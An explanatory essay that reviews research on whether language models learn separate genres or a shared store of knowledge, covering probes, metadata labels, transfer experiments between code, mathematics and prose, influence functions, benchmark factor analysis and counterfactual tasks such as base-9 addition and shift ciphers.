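Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tried this with genre in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, using Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For their first dataset, a version of Mistral wrote varied texts, and GPT-4 divided them into chunks and labelled each as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code. People then removed the mislabelled chunks. The second dataset was CORE, the collection of web pages with registers assigned by people, with those registers merged into eight categories. The team averaged the activations over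 each chunk or page and trained the probes on 80% of the data.

On the remaining 20%, the best probes reached an F1 score of 0.98 for the first dataset and 0.71 for CORE. (F1 penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels, and a perfect score is 1.) Probes did better with activations from deeper layers. They also did better than probes on a copy of Mistral with random parameters, so their performance depended partly on what Mistral had learned in training.

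The score of 0.98 is less impressive than the CORE score because a model wrote those texts on request, and they probably fit their categories neatly. The texts in CORE are more like a model's training data, and their categories overlap.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the comparison with the random copy that their probes do not rely on spurious correlations, which seems too strong. A trained model represents topic better than a random one does, and topic is often a good clue to genre, as GPT-4o's trouble with unfamiliar topics showed. A better test would be to train the probe on recipes and reports about food, then try it on instructions and reports about cars. Even a perfect probe would show only that the model represents genre, not that it uses genre to make predictions.

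In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) controlled for a different factor, recognition of a particular book, by keeping some novels out of training altogether. They trained language models to name the author or genre of single sentences of 20 to 50 words from novels, with 27 authors and five genres, such as horror and mystery. On the unseen novels, the two best models named the author correctly about 24% of the time, or 6.5 times as often as chance, and the genre about 50% of the time, or 2.5 times as often as chance. No author appeared twice in the genre collection, so a model could not find the genre by recognising the author's other books.

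This is a small test, with one held-out novel per genre, and the novels may have been in the models' pretraining data. Llama 3, one of the two models, could name the author of 42% of the sentences in the genre collection before any further training. It correctly identified Dickens for 88% of his sentences before the extra training, but for only 44% afterwards. Hicke and Mimno suggest that it lost some of what it had memorised, though the memorised material may only have become harder to retrieve.

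Their other experiments suggest that authors and genres are identified by partly different features. Punctuation and capital letters helped identify authors but not genres, which seem to depend more on broad topics. Pronouns and word order mattered for both. *LLMs Know More Than Words* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the broader distinction between poetry, drama and novels, and found that small BERT-type models generally had most difficulty telling novels from plays. The results show that single sentences carry signs of genre. But because the team trained the models to recognise these categories, the results are only weak evidence of what a model learns from prediction alone.

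### Does it help to tell a model where a text came from?

If working out the kind of text is a large part of learning to predict, labeling each document should make training faster. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They counted the loss only on the document, so the model was not trained to predict the name. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them.

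Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. They also tried other kinds of label, and tested each version on ten sets of questions, with five solved examples in the prompt:

| Label during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| None, but 240 billion tokens of text | 56.7% |
| Name of the website | 56.7% |
| A random code for each website | 56.7% |
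| A short description by another model, such as "technology leader biography" | 56.6% |
| Only the last part of the name, such as "org" | 56.2% |

With site names, the model did as well as one trained on 50% more text. The result with random codes is the most informative because a string such as "7dsjuj3a" contains no information about Wikipedia, so the benefit must have come from knowing which documents belong together. The differences are small and the team trained each version only once, but site names also helped with three other model sizes and two other collections of web text.

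The model trained with site names had a higher loss (average surprise) on ordinary text than the model trained with extra data, even though their test scores were equal, so loss was again an imperfect guide to ability.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, ran similar experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a different collection of text. Full web addresses sped up training. With five solved examples in the prompt, their model needed 60 billion training tokens to reach the score that an ordinary model reached with 100 billion. But replacing the address with a broad topic and a broad format, chosen from 24 of each, gave no benefit, and the score stayed at 46.7%. They also could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, perhaps because they used different data and a different testing program.

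A format label is close to a genre label, so this seems to count against the idea that models struggle to sort text into genres. It may only mean that models don't need the label, because a few words are usually enough to tell a recipe from a news report, whereas it can take pages to judge a particular site's reliability. The labels that worked were all fairly specific. Fan and colleagues suspect that the groups a model infers from web addresses differ from the categories people assign.

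*Beyond URLs* (2025) adds that the site name usually indicates format and quality, and the rest of the address indicates topic. In its experiments, the site name alone helped less than the full address, whereas Gao and colleagues found almost no difference.

Format labels did help steer a finished model. When Fan and colleagues put a suitable topic and format before the test questions, a model trained with such labels improved its score from 46.7% to 47.5%. This is the "Mark scheme" effect again. Training with labels had not taught the model more, but the label helped select from what it had already learned.

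Training with labels can also make a model worse at recognising kinds of text without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studies this with artificial grammars, where the researchers know the hidden category of every document. Models trained with labels were less accurate at inferring the category from a short prompt and caught up only when the prompt was longer. A model that is always given the label gets little practice at inferring it. Gao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they kept the site names until the end of training. Without a name in the prompt, that model's average score fell to 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for the ordinary model. Ordinary pretraining, which supplies no labels, therefore seems to teach a model to infer the kind of text from small clues.

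### Signs of a shared store

None of this shows whether a fact learned from one genre is available in another. The best evidence for sharing comes from languages, which differ even more on the surface than genres do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced how the model produced its answers using features, patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including ones for smallness and for opposites, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language.

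This is roughly what we would expect from a model that stores a fact once and can express it in several ways. But a language differs from a genre, because a French sentence and its English translation usually have the same purpose, while a recipe and a textbook have different ones.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to list the concepts a model is working with at a given moment. At each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and updates. The researchers measured how a small change to h in a middle layer would affect the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix, J, and used it to turn any h into a ranked list of words:

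scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final numbers into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later, though they might not appear in its actual answer.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these words often named something in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the model read code with a bug, the list showed that it had registered the bug. When it read a protein's raw sequence, the list included the protein's biological function. The researchers report that the model can use the same concept in many different operations, and compare this to a workspace where one process leaves a result for others to pick up. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary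 for general readers, compares what is in the workspace to a plan that people can describe, as opposed to the processing that adjusts their posture without their noticing.

The researchers then suppressed these representations. The model could still produce fluent text, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it had difficulty with more complex reasoning. Both sides of the argument can use this result. Fluency evidently doesn't require the processing that supports complex reasoning, as people who stress genre have long suspected. But the model also has this processing, and it is not tied to one kind of text.

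Sonnet 4.5 had been through post-training and could process images, so the experiment can't show that text alone produces such a workspace. The method is approximate, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also doesn't directly compare how a model uses the same fact in two genres.

### One store, many ways in

The evidence for genres and the evidence for sharing are compatible. The mixture needs only a small change:

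p(text) = Σ p(g) × p(text | g, K)

K is a single store of knowledge that every genre draws on, so the model would not need a separate copy of each fact for each genre. The genre determines which parts of K are relevant, how to express them and, in some cases, whether the writer would get them right. Probes would still find the genre, a heading would still change the score, and mistakes would still come in runs.

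Sharing facts across genres also saves space. Suppose there are 20 genres and a million facts, and every fact appears in every genre. Storing the facts separately for each genre would take 20 million entries, while a shared store would take one million, plus 20 sets of conventions. A network of limited size can use the saved space to learn something else, so training should favour sharing.

Sharing saves nothing when a fact occurs in only one genre, because there is no second copy to avoid, and training does little to make the fact available in other genres. So a real model probably falls between the two pictures, with widely repeated facts in a shared store and rarer ones closely tied to the texts they came from. The boiling point of water at altitude would be in the shared store, but a detail found only in the manuals for one make of steriliser might not be.

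On this view, nost's impression of barely connected subsystems could accurately describe the samples but not the model that produced them. If the model draws on a different part of the same store of knowledge for each kind of writer, its output will look like the work of many people who know different things. His own essay contains a hint of this. He notes that adjusting only a model's bias terms, a small set of its parameters, can give the benefits of fully retraining it on a task. He describes this as raising or lowering the prominence of patterns the model could already recognise.

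### What post-training does to the mixture

Post-training with human raters also raises and lowers the prominence of what is already there. In a common version, the reward for pleasing the raters comes with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. If every text in a genre earned the same reward r(g), the ideal result would be

new share of g ∝ p(g) × e^(r(g)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters prefer exam keys to forum posts so strongly that the exponential factor is 36 times as large for exam keys. Their share goes from 20% to 90%, and the expected accuracy on a bare question goes from 59% to just over 90%. Users would see a far more knowledgeable model, although all the knowledge was there before.

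If this were the whole effect, an assistant should still be able to write like anyone else when the context makes the genre clear. Reinhart and colleagues tested something close to this in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), which *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, 500 words of human text and asked for the next 500. Then they counted 66 of Biber's grammatical features. Compared with people, models with post-training used present participial clauses ("looking at the sea, she…") two to five times as often and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") one and a half to two times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

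A classifier correctly identified whether a text came from a person or from a particular one of the six models 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Reinhart and colleagues also reported that post-trained models wrote less like people than base models did, which suggests that post-training is a main cause of the differences.

A change in the shares alone would not explain this. If each of the 500 words were only 2% more probable in the original genre than in the assistant's usual style, together they would favour the original genre by about 20,000 to 1 (1.02^500), easily outweighing a preference of 36 to 1. So post-training has probably changed how the models write within each genre as well as how often they choose it. However, the request to continue a text may itself cue an assistant's reply, in which case the human text would not be the only evidence about genre.

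Other comparisons also show models moving text towards one style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, along with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. In Biber's terms, they were closer to the informational end, where people argue less from their own experience. Models asked to make only minimal edits to existing essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas people revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

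*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's style changes between registers differently from people's, and that prompting reduces some of its stylistic differences only slightly. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that models use a smaller range of words and phrases than people. In the paper's larger collections, the models used the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times and the human writers used it 870 times.

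Measuring such a shift takes care because people's writing varies too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore compares a model's continuation with the human one and divides the difference by the normal variation between two consecutive human-written passages. A model could also fail by being too uniform, even if its average were right.

Post-training also changes the model internally. The workspace paper compared a model with its own base version and found that post-training had given its internal concepts the assistant's point of view. Reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. When it played a character other than Claude, the workspace marked the replies as fictional. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that it was role-play "all the way down", but they were writing about base models.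 In this post-trained model, one role had apparently become the default and stayed partly active while the model played another.

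## Does learning one kind of text help with another?

If a model keeps widely repeated knowledge in a shared store, training it on one kind of text should make it better at others. The scaling argument depends on this effect being large. If a model mostly learns separate sets of conventions, training it on more recipes should improve the recipes it writes and little else. Researchers can test this by changing the mix of texts in the training corpus and measuring how the model's performance changes on other kinds of text.

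The result depends on what they take out. Most of these experiments keep the total amount of text fixed, so a model that gets more program code gets less of everything else. Suppose that, for some test, a token of code is worth k tokens of ordinary text. A model trained on T tokens, with a share m of them code, then has the equivalent of this much ordinary text:

T × (1 − m) + k × T × m = T × (1 − m × (1 − k))

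This exceeds T only if k is greater than 1. If k is 0.5, the model learns a fair amount from code that is useful for the test, but replacing a quarter of the text with code still leaves the equivalent of only 0.875 T, and the score falls. (Real exchange rates would also change with m, since the first billion tokens of anything usually help most.) A rise in the score is therefore strong evidence of transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of text or task caused by training on another, while a fall is only weak evidence against it.

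### Does code teach reasoning?

Code is a popular test case because it looks so unlike English prose. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from none to all. They tested the models on general-knowledge questions and on English reasoning tasks, such as completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to.

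Reasoning scores were highest with 25% code in the corpus, 3.4% above the score with none, and did not fall much until code reached 75%. World knowledge scores fell from the start, by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%. (These score changes are relative, so a 10% fall takes a score of 50 to 45.)

Changing the order of training had a larger effect. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It beat a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text by 8.8% on reasoning, although it had seen less than half as much text. The team's figures imply that it did about 14% worse on world knowledge.

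The reasoning result supports the scaling argument, because k must have been above 1. The loss of knowledge is only weak evidence for the argument from genre, because nobody expects code to contain facts such as the capital of Peru.

A model trained entirely on code scored 18.3% lower on reasoning than one trained entirely on text. This percentage understates the gap, because scores on multiple-choice tests include lucky guesses. On a test with four options, where guessing would score 25%, a relative fall of 18.3% would take a score of 40% to about 33%, removing about half of the margin over guessing.

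Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained two series of models. In the first, every model saw 132 billion tokens in total, with code replacing up to 90% of the English. In the second, every model saw 132 billion tokens of English plus up to the same amount of code. The models had 374 million parameters, and they trained five for each mixture.

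Two of their tests check for much the same ability in different forms. Both ask whether a model can combine familiar pieces in a way it hasn't seen, after some further training on the task. In one, the model has to translate a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a notation:

eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))

In the other test, the model has to turn an active English sentence into a passive one. More code improved performance on the first test and harmed it on the second, even in the series where the models had lost no English. A general ability to recombine things should have helped with both, so this result favours the argument from genre.

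The team also checked whether code had only taught the models to balance brackets, and found that it had not. The improvement on the notation test therefore seems to involve how the pieces of the notation fit together, although it didn't carry over to English output. Arithmetic scores also improved, peaking at 40% to 50% code in the fixed-total series. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, code mainly widened the spread of scores, helping considerably with some tasks and harming others. The average did not change significantly in the team's main analysis of the multiple-choice tasks.

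### What counts as code?

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) suspect that earlier experiments credited code with the effects of other text. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, included markup languages such as Markdown and HTML in their code data, though people often use these to format ordinary documents. Zhao and colleagues separated standalone programs, with the comments removed, from pages that mix code with explanation. They then removed the programs from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, kept the mixed pages, and replaced the programs with more of everything else.

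The model trained with the programs scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, on average, than the model trained without them. The two scored almost the same on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but the model trained with the programs scored 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench, a much harder set. The team concludes that pure code isn't a general aid to reasoning, and that the gains in earlier work may have come partly from the mixed pages.

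An experiment by Aryabumi and colleagues fits this account. They replaced 15% of a code-only corpus with software discussions, question-and-answer threads and notebooks that combine code with notes, and the reasoning score rose by 6.3%. So some of the apparent transfer from code to English reasoning may have been transfer from written explanations to other tasks that need explanation.

But code may still teach something about mathematics despite the fall in mathematics performance, because the model trained without code saw more mathematical text. If programs had taken up a fifth of the corpus, replacing them with more of everything else would have given that model 25% more mathematical text. Including code would have improved mathematics performance only if it helped more than that extra text.

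The same team removed the mathematics in a separate experiment, which showed clear transfer. Including mathematics raised scores on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, by 37.11%, even though it left less room for code. A defender of the argument from genre could fairly reply that contest problems are often mathematical puzzles whose answer is a program. Including mathematics also lowered scores on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code, by 17.30%, so the benefit didn't extend to programming as a whole.

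The kind of code matters as well. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) further trained existing models on small sets of 8,087 examples each. Code often improved reasoning more than natural language did, but the gains varied between models and tests, and moderately complex code worked best.

It is also hard to predict what will transfer. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026), which varied only 30% of the training mixture, training on a task had a detectable effect on that task in just 14 of 27 cases. How easily a model learned a family of tasks was also a poor predictor of how much that family helped with writing code. The programming score was highest when three-quarters of the variable part was text close to the programming test and the rest was artificial exercises. Using only the exercises gave a worse result than using none, so they could help, but mainly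 as a supplement to text close to the test.

### The same subject in a different form

Code and prose usually differ in subject as well as form, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of genre. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats. A format covers a page's style, intent and venue. Recipes, for example, count as tutorials.

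The topic and format classifications were nearly independent. They scored about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means a page's topic reveals nothing about its format and 1 means it reveals the format completely. So the team could change the mix of formats while leaving the mix of topics roughly unchanged.

To find a good mix, they trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicted how well each mixture would prepare a model for two tests. One was MMLU, the exam covering 57 subjects, and the other was HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday situation. Then they trained models with a billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each, using the mixtures the formula recommended:

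| Training mixture | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| Topics rebalanced | 31.4% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Formats rebalanced | 31.7% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| Both rebalanced | 32.7% | 60.1% | 54.6% |

Rebalancing the formats raised the average by 1.8 points, nearly as much as rebalancing the topics. The formula produced very different mixtures for the two target tests, with much more science, academic writing and question-and-answer forums for MMLU, and more home and hobbies and far more tutorials for HellaSwag. Many of HellaSwag's questions come from the instruction site WikiHow, so the test is partly made of tutorials, and the argument from genre predicts this kind of local gain.

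The team chose the mixture with only two tests in mind, but rebalancing both topics and formats also raised scores on six of the seven others. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, went from 44.0% to 49.0%. The tests mostly consist of short questions about science and everyday life, though, so the gains transferred between fairly similar tasks.

*Register Always Matters* reports a more surprising case. Models trained on news did among the worst on standard benchmarks. Adding opinion pages, such as reviews and sermons, to a mixture of instructions and informational text produced a much better model. Opinion pages don't look much like benchmark questions, so this seems to be transfer, although they also cover different subjects from the rest of the mixture.

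A stricter way to hold the subject fixed is to have a language model rewrite the same pages in different forms. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses ordinary prose and question-and-answer versions, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) adds lists, textbook-style passages and imitations of Wikipedia. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) compares four kinds of rewrite: FAQs, tables, tutorials and mathematics. The rewriting greatly changed the form of the pages. In the table versions, 59% of the lines belonged to tables, compared with about 1% in the originals.

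Models whose rewritten text consisted only of FAQs predicted a varied collection of text worse than models that had every style except FAQs. The difference appeared at all ten proportions of rewritten text and averaged 0.0226 bits per byte. Models that had only the mathematical rewrites were also limited to one style, but their average disadvantage was just 0.0032, so a lack of variety can't fully explain the FAQ result. Form made a difference even when the pages started from the same content. But the effect is small, the team trained one model per setting, and this part of the experiment measured prediction rather than reasoning.

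Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text, then used it to pick out mathematical texts that were laid out like code. These were heavily indented and averaged 4.4 derivation steps, compared with 3.4 in ordinary mathematical texts. The team swapped them in for some of the ordinary texts, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Scores on mathematics rose by 17.56% on average and by 47.78% on OlympiadBench, but they fell by 6.29% on GSM8K.

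Texts with long derivations apparently helped with problems that need long derivations and hurt performance on easier ones. This again looks like a local gain within a single subject. But the selected texts were about five times as long as the ordinary ones and may have covered harder mathematics, so the layout may not explain all of the gain.

### Which documents does an answer depend on?

Changing a corpus shows that some text was useful, but not what the model learned from it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead started from models' answers and looked for the training documents that had made those answers more likely.

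In principle, they could remove a document, train the model again, and see how the answer changed. That would be far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is the document, θ the model's parameters, L the loss on the document, and f the log-probability of the answer. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and H describes how sharply the overall loss curves around the trained parameters. The term −H⁻¹ × ∇L estimates how the parameters would move if training gave the document slightly more weight. Multiplying this term by ∇f shows whether that movement would make the answer more or less likely.

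Doing even this for the whole corpus takes about as much computing as pretraining, so the team used a sample of 5 million documents with 512 tokens each. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For mathematical questions, the team found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The sample did contain documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but they were not among the most influential.

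The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed how to do the calculation, sometimes with different numbers. Documents that made the answer to one slope question more likely tended to do the same for other slope questions. One influential document was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice exam question about the slope formula. Both helped the model write a step-by-step answer in ordinary English, although they belong to different genres.

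This is good evidence for the scaling argument because it suggests that the model had learned a procedure that did not depend on the form in which people had written it. A model would need to do something similar to answer the mountain hut warden's question.

The model seems to have learned fairly separate procedures for different types of mathematical problem, since a document's influence on one type was mostly unrelated to its influence on another. Documents about slopes, for example, did not appear to teach the model mathematics in general. Code was overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents, which fits the wider spread of scores that Petty and colleagues found when they added code.

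The most influential documents could lie outside the sample, in which case the models might be retrieving rare answers after all. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums. When they repeated the test with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, the pattern mostly disappeared. But some of the shared influence came from the way the documents set out their steps, so format was part of what the models learned.

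### Does one ability lie behind the scores?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the statistical sense of general intelligence that Pinker accepts. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models with factor analysis, the technique Biber used on grammar. In this case, models take the place of texts, and benchmark scores take the place of grammatical features. The simplest version assumes a single factor:

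score of model i on test j = λⱼ × gᵢ + remainder

g is the model's position on the common factor, and λ is how strongly the test depends on that factor. If the scores and the factor are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Two tests that each have a λ of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81. The analysis estimates the λs from the observed correlations and shows whether one factor is enough to explain them.

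In 2023, David Ilić reported a single general factor, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The research organisation Epoch AI later found a general dimension and a smaller second one. At first sight, these results seem to match what the scaling argument predicts.

But a large general factor could appear even if no training ever transferred. Suppose a model's skill in each genre depends only on the logarithm of how much text it has seen in that genre. Bigger models usually train on bigger corpora, which contain more recipes, more proofs and more court judgments. If the size of the corpus varies ten times as much between models as each genre's share does (both measured as the variance of the logarithm), the correlation between any two skills will be

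10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.91

The factor analysis would produce one strong factor, the size of the corpus. Similarly, athletes who train for more hours may do better at both swimming and archery, even if swimming doesn't improve their aim.

A better test compares models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Adding text of one kind then means removing text of another, so if the skills are separate, improving one should weaken another. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Magic Correlations* with nine mixtures of web pages, code and curated sources. They trained 240-million-parameter models on 12 billion tokens and one-billion-parameter models on 52 billion, then gave them 20 tests in four categories, such as science and common sense.

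Among the smaller models, a mixture that raised the score on one test often lowered scores on others in the same category, whereas among the larger models, scores within a category tended to rise together. This favours the scaling argument, since it suggests skills become more closely connected as models grow. However, this result concerns related tests, and the general factor is supposed to connect all tests.

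The evidence is also weak. With only nine mixtures, a correlation between two tests must exceed about 0.67 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Even scores on the same test, before and after further training on instructions, had an average correlation of only 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones. Some of the web collections may also have been better than others, which would raise several scores at once without any transfer between skills.

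### Are abilities added one at a time?

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng describes these models as being built piecemeal. He says the first wave became more general than earlier AI by training on the public web, which covers a vast range of subjects. Progress became harder once developers had used nearly all of it. To make a model handle a particular programming language, or a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of data about it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase the data. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

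If Ng is right, a model with many abilities can look generally intelligent because developers have trained it for each one. This would fit the argument from genre. A model would be good at tax law because somebody had collected texts about tax law, and its skill there would be no reason to expect it to do well in another subject.

The transfer experiments support him only in part. Training on mathematics improved models' performance in programming contests, and starting their training with code improved their reasoning in English. Developers didn't have to train for these gains separately. They may also collect specialist data mainly because their models lack facts, which skill at reasoning can't supply.

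Ng's case is stronger if developers also have to add methods of reasoning one at a time. Two findings suggest that they do, since different mathematical problems had separate influences and artificial exercises helped with code only as a supplement to more relevant text. But the first finding comes from a few kinds of school mathematics and the second from a single target skill, so neither shows how far methods of reasoning transfer in the largest models.

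Ng reports no measurements of his own, and he accepts that models generalise to a limited degree. He mainly compares them with people, who have seen far less text yet can adapt to a far wider range of tasks. In one example, about genre, he says a model pretrained on the whole public web still struggles to write in certain styles that many human editors could manage.

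## What happens when a task resembles nothing in the training text?

Most of the transfer experiments tested models on school mathematics, exam questions and everyday English, all of which people write about a great deal. Both sides expect a model to do fairly well on such tasks, but they disagree about tasks that people have rarely or never written about.

### Three kinds of novelty

A request for a recipe for a vegetable that a novelist invented last week has new content but belongs to a very old genre. The mountain hut warden's question needs a new combination of familiar skills, because the answer depends on both the boiling point of water at altitude and what it takes to kill germs. A computer game with no instructions, no stated goal and made-up shapes on the screen comes close to having no written precedent.

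The two arguments lead to these predictions:

| | Scaling argument | Argument from genre |
|---|---|---|
| New content in a familiar genre | Success | Success |
| New combination of familiar skills | Success, more often as models grow | Worse than on either skill alone, unless people often write about the combination |
| Task with no written precedent | Some success, improving with scale | Failure, or close to it |

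A success of the first kind is therefore poor evidence for either side. A task's category also depends on how one describes it. Few people write out sums in base 9, but many textbooks explain number bases, so base-9 addition could count as new content, a new combination, or nothing new.

It is also hard to know what a model has already seen, because the companies behind the largest models rarely publish their training data, and a corpus of trillions of words may contain something close to almost any test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a well-known series of reasoning puzzles, argues that the best models' reasoning still depended on how well their knowledge covered the subject, and that this leads to new forms of contamination. For example, a model might do well on a puzzle it has never seen because its developers trained it on thousands of similar ones.

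Keeping the test secret helps only partly. In October 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis revised its ranking of models to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* ("Google has the best AI in the world again"), the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. These models may have relied on training that resembled the old tasks, or the new tasks may be harder. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 59 points, two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But an average over nine tests is weak evidence of how either model would handle a new kind of task.

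### Changing one rule

A tester can change a rule in a familiar task instead of looking for a completely new one. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In base 10, 45 + 37 is 82, but in base 9 it is 83. The method is the same, so a model that has learned to add columns and carry should be able to do both.

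GPT-4 often did not. These are its scores when the prompt explained the changed rule and asked it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program does | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Opposite rule for the number of shapes | 100% | 61% |
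| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would score 50% in the chess task, so GPT-4 did little better than chance with the swapped pieces. Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 a much easier question under each changed rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. It got 90% of those right, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain most of its poor performance.

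The results for other bases fit the argument from genre particularly well. Base 9 and base 11 are closest to base 10, but GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which programmers use often. On this task, how often people write about a base seems to have mattered more than how similar it is to base 10.

One reply is that a changed rule can make a task harder as well as less familiar, and that people might also make more mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues accept that people could do worse under time pressure, but they expect people to manage if they have time to check their work. They did not test this hypothesis on people.

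Their own follow-up gives a stronger reply. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score on two-digit addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9, and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8. Sixteen examples cannot cover the thousands of possible sums, so the model must have had something more general than a table of answers. Models that did well on the usual tasks also tended to do well on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

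These models are from 2023, so we can't infer from their scores what current models can do in base 9. But the experiment shows how misleading a high score on the usual version of a task can be, since someone who saw only GPT-4's 98.2% would naturally conclude that it could add.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Codes let researchers keep the procedure the same and change only how familiar the answer is. In a shift cipher, the sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "tea" into "grn". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, so a program that followed them would decode a proverb and a row of unrelated words equally well.

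Language models have a reason to do worse on the unrelated words. If a model treats decoding as prediction, then by Bayes' rule

p(message | code) ∝ p(message) × p(code | message)

The last factor measures how well the message fits the coded letters, and p(message) measures how likely someone is to write it. As an invented example, suppose the model sometimes miscounts, so that the letters favour the correct word over another by only 10 to 1. If the other word is 50 times as common in that context, the model will favour it by 5 to 1. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports mistakes of roughly this kind. When the models went badly wrong, they often produced a well-known saying or quotation. GPT-4 also decoded one unrelated message as a sentence about ciphers, apparently because the instructions had mentioned them.

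OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, had extra training on reasoning problems and produced a long hidden chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments with it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the answer was very likely text, but only 47% when the answer was very unlikely. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

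This is new content in a familiar genre, so both sides would normally expect success. The results show that, at least for o1, success also depends on the content being fairly likely for the genre. A defender of the scaling argument could reply that people have a similar weakness, since proofreaders often read the word they expect instead of the misprint. The comparison is fair for a quick glance, but someone decoding letter by letter would probably notice that the letters did not spell a proverb.

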